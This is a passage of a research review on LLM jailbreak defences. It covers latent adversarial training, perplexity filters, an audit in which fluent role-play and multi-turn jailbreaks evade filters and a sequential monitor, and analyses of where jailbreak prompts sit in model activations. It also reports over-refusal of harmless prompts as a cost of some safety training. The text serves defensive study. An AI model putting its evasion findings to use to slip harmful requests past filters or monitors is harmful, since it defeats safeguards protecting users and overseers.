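Latent adversarial training disrupts the model's activations instead of its prompt. Researchers add a vector at one layer to push the model towards answering a harmful request, then train it to refuse despite the vector. Earlier versions usually push towards one fixed harmful answer. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 64 vectors that change the later layers in different ways, without a target answer. Some of these vectors led to answers written as code, while others led to role-play or a change of language.

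They trained three open models on 1,000 directly worded harmful requests, 1,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. They then tested the models on seven types of attack absent from the training data, and the table shows two of them. The attack scores are averages from StrongREJECT, an automated grader of harmful answers, and lower is safer. The last column gives needless refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless borderline requests.

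| Model and training | Multilingual attack | Code-style attack | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, one fixed target | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, varied vectors | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, one fixed target | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, varied vectors | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
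| Mistral 7B, original | 34.5 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B, one fixed target | 11.3 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B, varied vectors | 6.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

Training with one fixed target carried over well to other languages but hardly at all to code-style attacks, while training with varied vectors worked for both. This is some of the best evidence for the coverage explanation, because resistance to code-style attacks appeared when training included code-style failures. A general disposition to refuse doesn't explain the pattern, since the models trained on one fixed target refused harmless requests more often and still did much worse on the code-style attack. However, the training covered types of internal disruption, and the harmful requests themselves stayed plain.

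An experiment on Qwen2.5 7B compared a single vector with the 64 most dissimilar vectors from a set of 512, and with the full set. The 64 did as well as all 512, and the single vector did worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than number. That is plausible, but separating the effects of diversity and number would require a comparison with 64 similar vectors.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, suggest why training on plain requests might protect against many disguises at once. Six very differently worded attacks all reduced activity along a direction in the activations whose removal stops a model refusing, by as much as 83%. If the attacks exploit the same weak point in the model, developers can strengthen it without covering each attack separately.

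Researchers trained five models on 5,000 harmful prompts while removing the refusal directions found so far, which forced the models to develop other ways of refusing. The average success rate across the six attacks fell from about 28% to 1.6%, even though three of the attacks were optimised against each defended model. The effect on harmless requests varied widely between models. On 50 XSTest prompts, Gemma 2 9B's answer rate fell from 100% to 76%, while Qwen2.5 14B's rose from 94% to 96%. Training had included 200 other XSTest prompts, so these figures may understate how often the models refuse less familiar harmless requests.

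### Transfer between attack families and languages

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on three types of harmful prompt also protects against six others. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns how much to amplify or weaken the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. They used only 30 training examples, half of them harmless, and tested five models on all nine types.

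The harmful training examples came in equal numbers from plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and optimised suffixes. Across all nine types, the trained models rejected 96.58% of harmful prompts on average, compared with about 71% for the undefended models. But five of the six unseen attacks also use an automated search for token strings, so they closely resemble the optimised suffixes in the training data.

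For a test with adaptive attacks, the researchers trained models on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. These models rejected 85% of the attacks, compared with 59% for the undefended models. Fifteen plain requests can hardly have covered all the regions these attacks come from, so they more likely strengthened an existing refusal mechanism.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) found more benefit from wider coverage. It compared a model trained on about 63,000 examples from WildJailbreak with one trained on a mixture of about 80,000 that also included three other attack methods. The second model was better at resisting TAP and ReNeLLM, two attacks that were in neither training set. However, it also had more training data, and TAP is closely related to PAIR, one of the methods in the mixture. The result is good evidence that training on one attack helps against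 similar ones, but weaker evidence about dissimilar ones.

Adding safety data in more languages seems to help least in the languages where training data is scarcest. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which multilingual safety training cut harmful answers by 10–30% in languages with plenty of text online but by less than 10% in languages with little. The experimenters suspected that the problem began in pretraining. If so, a few safety examples in a rare language can't make up for a model's poor grasp of the language. The result is old for this field, and it seems to conflict with the good transfer to multilingual attacks that Chen, Wang and colleagues report without any training on other languages. The choice of languages could explain the difference.

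### A filled gap or a general tendency to refuse

The clearest case of a general tendency to refuse comes from López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 requests for political manipulation and propaganda. Its refusal rate on new requests of this kind rose from 9% to 85%, and its share of unsafe answers on three broad tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%.

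The political data can't have covered everything in those broad tests, so refusal spread well beyond the region where training supplied examples. This is an extreme case, however, because the training data for this run contained only refusals, and a model that refused everything would have fitted them perfectly.

Adding harmless examples to safety training can reduce needless refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of political requests on the same subject, one manipulative and one legitimate. In one comparison, adding about 5,000 of the legitimate requests to training cut refusals of new legitimate requests from 33% to 4%, while refusals of their manipulative counterparts fell only from 92% to 88%. This looks much more like a local correction than a general drop in refusals, though the test pairs came from the same generator as the training requests and covered the same broad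 topic.

Two models can also score nearly the same on attacks for different reasons. When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on the same 30 examples, the models rejected 96.14% of harmful prompts, almost the same share as models with adjusted attention heads. But they answered only 25% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 98% for the attention-head method. Full fine-tuning mostly made the models more likely to refuse requests in general, while the attention-head method preserved the distinction between harmful and harmless ones.

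A broad change in disposition doesn't have to make a model refuse more harmless requests. In 2026, OpenAI reported that including a small amount of training on beneficial traits improved a model's behavior in situations well beyond those in the training data for those traits. In the toy model, this resembles a larger weight on harm, which would improve refusal of harmful requests in many formats without causing refusals of harmless ones.

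A better experiment would start with requests that a model refuses when they are stated plainly but answers when they are disguised. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) already selects its training examples this way and trains the model to treat both versions the same. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* also uses pairs, but its test prompts have the same format as its training prompts, so it measures how well the training transfers to new requests, not to new disguises.

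Researchers could separate the explanations by training two copies of the model. The first would train on a single family of disguises, with harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered, and the second on the same number of plain requests. Researchers would then test both copies on harmful and harmless requests in the trained disguise, a similar one and an unrelated one. If only the first copy improved, and only on the trained disguise and its close relatives, missing examples probably caused the original failure. If both improved equally on every disguise without refusing more harmless requests, the model had probably already learned the relevant information but failed to apply it.

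The evidence so far points towards the second outcome for role-play and some other fluent jailbreaks. Code-style attacks and languages with little text online look more like real gaps.

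## How probable jailbreak prompts are as text, and what perplexity filters catch

Claim A is fairly easy to test for text, because a language model assigns a probability to any string of tokens. If jailbreaks lie in low-density regions, a model trained on ordinary writing should give them low probabilities. Developers could then score every prompt before it reaches the chatbot and block the improbable ones, which is the simplest version of claim D. The reference distribution in this test is the scoring model's training text, which may differ from both the safety-training data and what users type.

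### Perplexity of whole prompts and of short windows

Most filters of this kind use perplexity. For a prompt of *n* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

The scoring model gives each token *x*ᵢ a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average logarithm of these probabilities. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers often use for scoring, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its perplexity would be 50,257 if it gave every token the same probability at every step.

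Suppose a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens with an average log-probability of −3, followed by a 20-token suffix with an average of −10. The ordinary part has a perplexity of about 20 (e³) and the suffix about 22,000 (e¹⁰). But the average over all 40 tokens is −6.5, which gives a perplexity of about 665. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would pass the whole prompt, though it would flag the suffix if it scored the suffix separately.

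Some filters therefore score short windows of text and flag a prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* presents a method for detecting individual suspicious tokens, taking their neighbours into account.

A filter that checks windows is more likely to flag a long harmless prompt than a short one, because the long prompt contains more windows. Suppose one in a thousand harmless ten-token windows exceeds the threshold. A 1,000-token prompt contains 100 separate windows, so if they were independent, the filter would flag 9.5% of harmless prompts of that length. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more suffixes through.

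### Why high likelihood doesn't mean normal

A perplexity filter treats improbable text as suspicious and probable text as safe. The same assumption failed when image researchers applied it to pictures. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses generative models that were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but assign higher likelihood to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

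*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) measured the gap in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. A model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.12 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.13 on SVHN, a set of house-number photos. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the average difference is about 3,000 bits per image, or a probability ratio of about 2 to the power 3,000. Yet models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate pictures that look like house numbers.

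Part of the explanation may be the gap between a distribution's densest region and its typical set, where almost all samples fall. In a standard bell-curve distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the typical set is a shell about 31.6 units from the centre. The natural logarithm of the density falls by half the squared distance from the centre, so it is 500 nats lower at the shell, which makes the centre about 10²¹⁷ times as dense. Samples still don't land near the centre, because there is so little space there. Halving the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions divides its volume by about 10³⁰¹, which more than cancels the extra density.

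Strings of symbols behave the same way. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but real sequences almost always have about 600 heads. Under a perfect model of the coin, the all-heads sequence has a perplexity of 1.67, and a typical sequence has a perplexity of 1.96. A filter that flags only high perplexity would therefore pass the all-heads sequence, even though the coin essentially never produces it.

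Nalisnick and colleagues propose a test that also flags inputs with suspiciously high likelihood. It takes a batch of *M* inputs and calculates

| −(1/*M*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₘ) − *H* |

where *H* estimates the distribution's entropy, the average value of −log *p* for ordinary data. If the result exceeds a limit set on held-out data, the batch lies outside the typical set. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches containing two images and all batches containing ten, while flagging about 1% of ordinary batches.

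It worked much less well on other pairs of datasets. A model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave faces and CIFAR-10 images nearly the same likelihoods, so no test based on average likelihood could separate the two sets, even with large batches. A prompt filter also has to judge one prompt at a time, although the tokens in a long prompt partly serve as a batch.

### The entropy explanation

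Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a simpler explanation of the house-number result. If a model *P* scores data from another distribution *Q*, the average log-likelihood is

−KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) − *H*(*Q*)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the model fits *Q*. The second, the entropy of *Q*, is larger for more varied data. Simple data can therefore score well even if the model fits them poorly.

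For example, suppose a model fits its own data perfectly and those data have an entropy of 10, so their average log-likelihood is −10. Unfamiliar but simpler data with a divergence of 3 and an entropy of 4 average −7, so the model gives them a higher likelihood than its own data. House numbers are visually simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles, which fits this explanation, though Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem didn't measure the entropies.

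The formula also shows how the typicality test can fail. Unfamiliar data with a divergence of 6 and an entropy of 4 average −10, the same as the ordinary data. Similarly, a fluent jailbreak could pass a perplexity filter because its wording may be about as predictable as an ordinary prompt's, even if its request is different.

One remedy for images is to subtract the log-likelihood under a second, more general model, which cancels the entropy term because it is the same for both. Zhang and colleagues found that a model that predicts each pixel only from nearby pixels is a good candidate for this role. It matched the full model's score of 2.13 on SVHN, but scored 3.25 on CIFAR-10, where the full model scored 3.12 (lower is better). Nearly all the likelihood of SVHN's house numbers came from local texture, and using the whole image helped only with the familiar photographs in CIFAR-10.

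Perplexity also seems to depend heavily on local features. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

Reversing the text's meaning raised its perplexity much less than a typing error did. This is only one example, but it shows why perplexity can be a poor measure of meaning.

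### Density depends on the model and the coordinates

All these scores come from a model of the data, and they can depend heavily on which model is used. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained generative models on points in two separate clusters. These models learn to transform a simple starting distribution into the distribution of the data. When the starting distribution was a single bell curve, points outside both clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of real data. When it had two peaks, the outside points averaged −40.11. The data were two-dimensional, so the poor result with one peak didn't depend on high-dimensional geometry.

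Le Lan and Dinh's objection about the choice of coordinates also applies to the typicality test. In the 1,000-dimensional example, replacing each coordinate with its percentile makes the density 1 everywhere, so the centre loses its 500-nat advantage. Every point then has the expected log-density, so the test would flag nothing.

The probability of a string of text doesn't have this problem, but perplexity has a smaller version of it because its calculation divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Two models can give a string the same total log-probability of −60 while one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 20. The string's perplexity is then about 148 under the first model and 20 under the second, so a threshold chosen for one model can't simply be reused for another.

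*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses a filter based on an n-gram model instead of a large language model, partly because scores from large language models aren't comparable. An n-gram model estimates probabilities by counting short sequences of tokens in a large body of text. Its scores are easier to interpret because one can look up which sequences were rare. Successful optimised attacks contained pairs of tokens that are rare in or absent from ordinary text.

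### Optimised suffixes

Early results on optimised suffixes strongly supported claim A. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 attack prompts with the suffix search that was standard at the time and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Nearly all the others exceeded 200, apart from a small group of prompts that still had the search's starting suffix, a row of exclamation marks.

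That small group illustrates the typical set. Prompts ending in 20 spaced exclamation marks had a perplexity below 18, because after the first few marks the next one is easy to predict. Few people write that way, yet a perplexity filter would score these prompts as more normal than most ordinary text. They were harmless because this starting suffix didn't get past the model's refusals.

Alon and Kamfonas compared the attacks with about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources, including conversations, reading-comprehension questions and requests about code. Most had low perplexity, but some scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of the high-scoring prompts were only a few words long.

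Perplexity varies more for short prompts because it averages over fewer tokens. Suppose ordinary tokens have independent log-probabilities with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 3. A perplexity threshold of 1,000 corresponds to an average log-probability of −6.9. That is 13 standard deviations below the mean for a 100-token prompt but only 2.6 for a four-token prompt, so a few harmless four-token prompts will exceed the threshold.

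Optimised suffixes make prompts longer, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set, excluding those with the starting suffix. It scored 94.2% on a measure that counts missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000. But it caught none of the test set's 23 human-written jailbreaks, which came from a collection of 79 prompts that people had shared for jailbreaking GPT-4. Their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

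The experiment is a limited test of claim A because Alon and Kamfonas labelled prompts by their purpose, not by whether they worked. The 90% figure therefore describes attempted attacks. A filter should catch failed attempts too, but claim A concerns prompts that get harmful answers. The n-gram result partly fills this gap because it concerns successful attacks.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compared 128 machine-optimised strings with queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Perplexity under a small Llama model separated the two almost perfectly. The strings were fingerprints, not jailbreaks. A model's owner uses fingerprints to check whether someone else is running a copy of the model. The result probably carries over to optimised jailbreak suffixes, because the same kind of search produces them.

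The fingerprint paper also describes a case in which perplexity is the best possible test. The most powerful way to decide which of two known sources produced a string is to compare how probable the string is under each. If one source is a language model and the other picks tokens uniformly at random, the random source gives every string of the same length the same probability, so only the probability under the language model matters, and perplexity measures that. Gibberish suffixes are close to this case, but persuasive appeals are not, because the alternative source is a person writing fluent English.

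Even suffix attacks can have low perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas cite a windowed filter by Jain and colleagues that blocked 80% of attacks designed with knowledge of it, but also rejected roughly 7% of harmless prompts. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, found that suffix attacks designed to evade a whole-prompt filter can have lower perplexity than natural text and still succeed. The high perplexity scores from 2023 therefore partly reflect how attackers searched at the time, when they had no reason to make their suffixes look natural.

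### An audit of fluent jailbreaks

Semantic jailbreaks are a harder test for both claims. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six published defences on models that people can run on their own computers. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. Most techniques involved framing, such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The researchers tested each prompt on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. An automated judge decided whether each attack succeeded, and three people checked some of its decisions.

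Their perplexity filter scored windows of ten tokens at five thresholds. The 100 prompts, six models and five thresholds gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, including 346 successful jailbreaks.

The table shows attack success rates with no defence and with the filter. The last column comes from a separate test of multi-turn attacks with a different defence.

| Model | No defence | Perplexity filter | Multi-turn attack, with monitor |
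|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 5% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1.2% | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 11% | 56.1% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 52% | 59.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 34.9% |

The attack success rate against Phi-4 fell by more than half, but nothing was flagged for high perplexity, so those detections can't explain the drop. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 records in which no perplexity score exceeded a threshold, which may explain some of the change. Gemma and DeepSeek went from no successful attacks to a few. A filter that flags nothing shouldn't make a model less safe, so some of the differences between the first two columns are probably random variation between runs.

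Zero detections in 3,000 tests is also weaker evidence than zero in 3,000 independent tests, because the same 100 prompts appear 30 times each and a prompt that passes the most sensitive threshold must pass the others. If we treat the 100 prompts as a random sample of public jailbreaks, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be very poor for a filter. With 3,000 independent tests, that upper limit would be about 0.1%.

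The audit's sample was not random. Pratap and colleagues define a semantic jailbreak as one with perplexity in the range of ordinary text and no short passage whose removal would stop it from working. A filter that looks for unusual perplexity will miss prompts that fit this definition. We therefore can't use the audit to estimate what share of all jailbreaks are fluent. But it does show that fluent jailbreaks still work on some 2026 models, which refutes the general version of claim A when ordinary text is the reference.

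How well the jailbreak prompts work depends heavily on the model. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, and Granite and Phi-4 account for 315 of the 346 successes. For the other four models, the single-turn test is a poor measure of how much protection a filter adds, because there was almost nothing to block. The prompts were also already public, so developers may have included some of them in safety training.

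The researchers used existing prompts and didn't revise them to get past a particular defence, so none of the attacks was adaptive. Adaptive attacks presumably wouldn't have improved the filter's results, since an attacker who knew about the filter could do at least as well as one who didn't. The limitation does matter for the models' results, because refusing 100 known prompts is much easier than refusing new ones written for that model.

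Pratap and colleagues describe the perplexity boundary as inverted, with jailbreaks scoring at or below the level of harmless prompts. They conclude that no threshold could catch these attacks without also blocking most ordinary traffic. That may be right, and it agrees with what Alon and Kamfonas found for human-written prompts. But the audit didn't run the filter on harmless traffic, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause.

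These results also count against claim C. Granite answered more than half of the fluent prompts, and their success can't be due to improbable wording. The geometric explanation could still hold if these prompts are improbable relative to the safety-training data or produce unusual activations in the model, but perplexity under a general language model doesn't measure either.

### Ordinary messages in a harmful conversation

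The audit's multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over four messages. Of 6,000 conversations, 1,000 per model, 42.10% ended in a successful jailbreak. All four models that had refused every single-turn prompt failed in some of these conversations, and DeepSeek-R1 failed in about three-quarters of its conversations.

The defence in this test was a sequential monitor, not the perplexity filter. After each message, the monitor gives the conversation a score *ℓ* for evidence of harm and updates a running total:

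new total = max(0, old total + *ℓ*)

The monitor keeps a total that suspicious messages raise and innocent ones lower, but never below zero. It stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. If four messages score −0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the total ends at 0.4, so a monitor with a threshold of 2 would not stop the conversation.

This rule is close to optimal for detecting a change quickly, provided that messages score above zero on average once an attack begins. The multi-turn attacks apparently didn't meet that condition. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.11% of successful jailbreaks (306 of 2,526) and in 15.1% of the conversations that didn't end in a jailbreak, so alarms were, if anything, slightly more common when the attack failed. Gemma's conversations set off the most alarms (26.8%), although Gemma was the second-hardest model to jailbreak, after OLMo.

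The test included no multi-turn conversations without the monitor, so we can't tell whether the monitor prevented any jailbreaks. Half of the conversations used a keyword-based scorer and half used a language model, and the main figures combine them, but one scorer might have done considerably better than the other.

The result is only indirect evidence about density, because the monitor scored harm and the audit didn't report perplexity for these messages. But a perplexity filter probably wouldn't do better, because each message is an ordinary question that follows naturally from the previous answer. Scoring the messages in context would, if anything, make them look more predictable.

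### Harmless code, other languages and typing errors

Claim D also requires that a filter leave harmless prompts alone, which is difficult mainly because people have many innocent reasons to write improbable text. Alon and Kamfonas found that, among harmless prompts, high perplexity was especially common in short phrases containing code, mathematical expressions, non-English words, misspellings or unusual symbols.

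Typing errors raise perplexity most in short prompts. "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of 1,045 under GPT-2, just above the threshold of 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas. If the sentence is about five tokens long, the extra letter adds roughly 10 nats of surprise. The same 10 nats would raise the perplexity of a 100-token prompt by only about a tenth. A filter that scores short windows doesn't average over the whole prompt, so one badly misspelled word can make it flag a long, otherwise ordinary message.

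Alon and Kamfonas could not compute a perplexity for some one-word messages that are normal in conversation, such as "yes", "continue" and "thanks", because the scoring model had no earlier token from which to predict them. A filter could score these messages with the previous ones as context, but that would also make a multi-turn attack look more ordinary.

A scoring model trained mostly on English tends to assign low probability to text in other languages, so a filter that relies on it may reject harmless questions in those languages. Developers could reduce these errors by using a multilingual scoring model or setting a separate threshold for each language, but translated attacks would then look normal too. A harmful question in fluent Finnish is about as probable, relative to other Finnish text, as a harmless one. Similarly, a filter that accepts programs as ordinary input would probably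 accept a harmful request written as a program. Safety training seems to have some of its clearest gaps in rare languages and code-style prompts, and a filter strict enough to cover those gaps would also reject many legitimate prompts in these formats.

The trade-off is better for a service that accepts only English prose, because few of its users have a reason to submit long strings of gibberish. A perplexity filter takes little compute and could block unmodified suffix attacks while rarely blocking legitimate users, though the share of its alarms that are real attacks also depends on how rare attacks are. It would not catch a role-play prompt in good English.

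## Where jailbreak prompts land in a model's hidden activations

Perplexity measures how unusual a prompt is as text, but whether a model refuses depends on its activations. Claims A and C therefore need a separate test of those activations.

Most researchers look at the activations for the last token of the prompt. The model predicts the first word of its answer from that position, and by then attention has brought in information from the rest of the prompt. In an open model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each layer typically produces about 4,000 numbers at that position, so each prompt is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Plainly harmful requests tend to gather in one part of this space and harmless requests in another, though the two groups can overlap.

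A jailbreak prompt that falls outside the group of refused prompts may land in an empty region, far from both refused and harmless prompts, or among the harmless prompts, in one of the most crowded parts of the space. Only landing in an empty region fits claim A when ordinary prompts are the reference. If jailbreaks land among harmless prompts, earlier layers mistakenly gave a harmful request the activations of a harmless one.

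Researchers often describe both outcomes as leaving the harmful region, and several of their measurements can't distinguish the two.

### A closed boundary around harmful prompts

Gao and colleagues make the most direct case that jailbreak prompts land in an empty region of a model's activations. They ran 32,507 prompts through Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023. The set contained 20,000 harmless instructions, 8,556 harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreak prompts from seven attacks.

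They wanted a large sample because earlier studies, most with about 100 prompts or fewer of each kind, had disagreed about where jailbreaks land. When they redrew three of the earlier plots with more prompts, the jailbreaks' position changed in all three. In the first, most jailbreaks had fallen on the harmless side, but with thousands of prompts about half lined up with harmful ones. In the second, jailbreaks had been close to harmless prompts, but with 500 of each kind they were separate from both groups. In the third, jailbreaks had been between the two groups, but with more prompts they fell on the harmful side. The larger plots also disagree with one another, perhaps because they don't all use the same method to reduce the activations to two dimensions.

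The main plots by Gao and colleagues are also two-dimensional. Harmful prompts form a compact cluster in these plots, and jailbreaks lie mostly outside it, in regions of their own. Gao and colleagues conclude that a closed boundary surrounds the harmful cluster and that a prompt can escape refusal by crossing it in any direction. The more usual view is that a flat boundary separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so only movement towards the harmless side helps a prompt escape refusal.

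To test this, they added a vector of length *r*, pointing in a random direction, to the activations of harmful prompts at one layer. Without this vector, the model refused more than 99% of the prompts. As *r* increased, refusals became rarer at all four layers shown, falling steeply over a narrow range of *r*, about 10 to 20 at the first layer.

A random direction suits this test because nearly all of the shift leads away from both groups. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction, so a shift of 20 units moves a prompt about 0.3 units towards or away from the harmless group. If the model gives coherent harmful answers after this shift, leaving the populated region is enough to defeat refusal, as claims B and C predict.

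They also drew a ball around the centre of the harmful activations, large enough to hold 80% of them. For the various attacks, fewer than 40% of jailbreak activations fell inside it.

### Problems with the boundary experiments

The random-shift experiment counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, so garbled answers counted too. A large enough random shift will ruin everything a model can do, including refusing. In one published example, the model refused after a shift of 5, complied at 30, declined in a fragment at 80, and began a slide presentation on the harmful topic at 100. The answers at 30 and 100 were coherent, which is some evidence that refusal can fail before the model breaks down. But the refusal at 80 doesn't fit a single boundary between refusing and complying that a prompt crosses once. A useful control would apply the same shifts to harmless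 prompts and record when the answers stop making sense.

The shift needed to defeat refusal was larger in later layers, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the boundary expanding with depth. A simpler explanation is that activations usually get larger with depth, so a shift of the same length has less effect in later layers.

The 40% figure is also less striking because small changes can move many points out of a high-dimensional ball. Suppose harmful activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all of them lie about 64 units from the centre, and a ball of radius 64.6 holds 80% of them. If another group has the same spread but its centre is 10 units away, about 40% of it lies inside. A group with the same centre and 1% more spread would have about 47% inside. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which weakens the effect. Still,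 the figure alone doesn't show whether jailbreaks moved far, or whether they moved towards harmless prompts, many of which may also lie outside the ball.

Many of the jailbreaks also appear to have failed, although Gao and colleagues describe the prompts in their plots as successful. In a later test of six of the seven attacks, the undefended model refused 82% of the prompts from AdvPrompter, which supplied nearly half of the jailbreak sample. Each of the six refusal rates corresponds to a whole number of prompts at the sample size used for the plots, so the test probably used the same prompts. If so, the model refused 2,132 of 3,590 prompts, or about 59%. The true share may be lower, because the test treats phrases as short as "As an" as signs of refusal. Even so, the model seems to have refused many prompts that left the harmful cluster, which counts against the idea that crossing the boundary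 is enough for a jailbreak to succeed.

An experiment in the opposite direction is more informative about causes. The researchers moved extreme activation values at a few layers towards the average for harmful prompts, putting the jailbreaks inside the ball. Refusals rose from 5% to 98% for suffixes optimised for a single request, but only from 2.5% to 21% for AutoDAN, an automated search that produces readable prompts. Extreme activations therefore seem to be partly why the optimised suffixes work. Most AutoDAN prompts still worked without extreme values, so their success must depend largely on something else.

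### Jailbreaks that resemble safe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that successful attacks produce activations more like those of safe inputs. They used an artificial language to control exactly what safety training covered. Each input combines tasks with the material to perform them on, and only some combinations are unsafe, just as "design" is harmless before "a bicycle" but not before "a bomb". They trained a small transformer to perform the tasks, then to return a blank token for unsafe combinations.

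This let them build jailbreaks that match the two failure modes Wei and colleagues proposed. For competing objectives, they combined a safe task with an unsafe one. For mismatched generalisation, they used a task symbol that never appeared in safety training but had the same meaning as one that did, like a word translated into another language.

Their measure of position is

*τ*(*x*) = (distance from *x* to the unsafe average) − (distance from *x* to the safe average)

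After safety training, *τ* was positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, especially in later layers. Among successful attacks, the most effective types were closer to safe inputs by the same measure than a type that succeeded 31.5% of the time. One of the most effective types succeeded 97.2% of the time under one training method.

They also examined how safety training changed the model's weights. If *W* is a layer's weight matrix before safety training and Δ*W* is the change, the layer turns an incoming vector *a* into *Wa* + Δ*Wa*. The second term was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. For the strongest jailbreaks it was also small, so the layer processed them almost as it had before safety training. Increasing Δ*W* beyond its trained size made one of the weaker safety-trained models more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe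 inputs. Presumably the jailbreaks still produced a small Δ*Wa*, and amplifying it restored some refusals.

This account is plausible, but neither measurement rules out that jailbreak prompts land in an empty region. Suppose the safe and unsafe averages are 10 units apart. An input at the safe average has a *τ* of 10. An input 100 units beyond it, directly away from the unsafe average, is 110 units from the unsafe average and 100 from the safe one, so its *τ* is also 10, even if no other inputs are nearby. The weight measurement has the same limitation. Δ*Wa* is zero for any vector perpendicular to the directions that Δ*W* responds to, whether that vector lies in a crowded region or an empty one. An empty region where Δ*Wa* is zero would resemble the directions outside the data subspace in the linear classifier, where training never adjusted the weights.

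A third measurement does give slight evidence that jailbreaks land in the harmless region. Jain and colleagues calculated how strongly the model's most confident output responds to small changes in the input. Safety training lowered this sensitivity for unsafe inputs and raised it for safe ones, and the values for the stronger jailbreaks overlapped with those for safe inputs. If jailbreaks landed where training had not constrained the response, their sensitivity could have been almost anything, so the overlap is easier to explain if the model processes them as safe inputs.

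Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models also separated safe instructions from unsafe ones, which suggests that the clusters aren't specific to the artificial language. But the main evidence about attacks comes from the small model.

### Following a prompt from layer to layer

A prompt's position can change as it passes through the model. In *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang and colleagues tracked this by comparing each prompt with a reference set of harmless and harmful prompts. At each layer, they ranked the reference set by distance from the prompt, nearest first, and recorded the ranks of the nearest harmless and nearest harmful examples. If the nearest harmless example ranks first and the nearest harmful one ranks fortieth, the 39 reference prompts closest to the new prompt at that layer are all harmless.

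Zhang and colleagues' plot of AutoDAN prompts shows little separation in the first ten layers. At layers 16 to 20, the jailbreaks have more harmful neighbours, and after about layer 22 they move towards harmless ones. Some move back and forth several times. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the harmful request and the text wrapped around it having opposing effects on the activations, with the wrapper's effect usually stronger in later layers.

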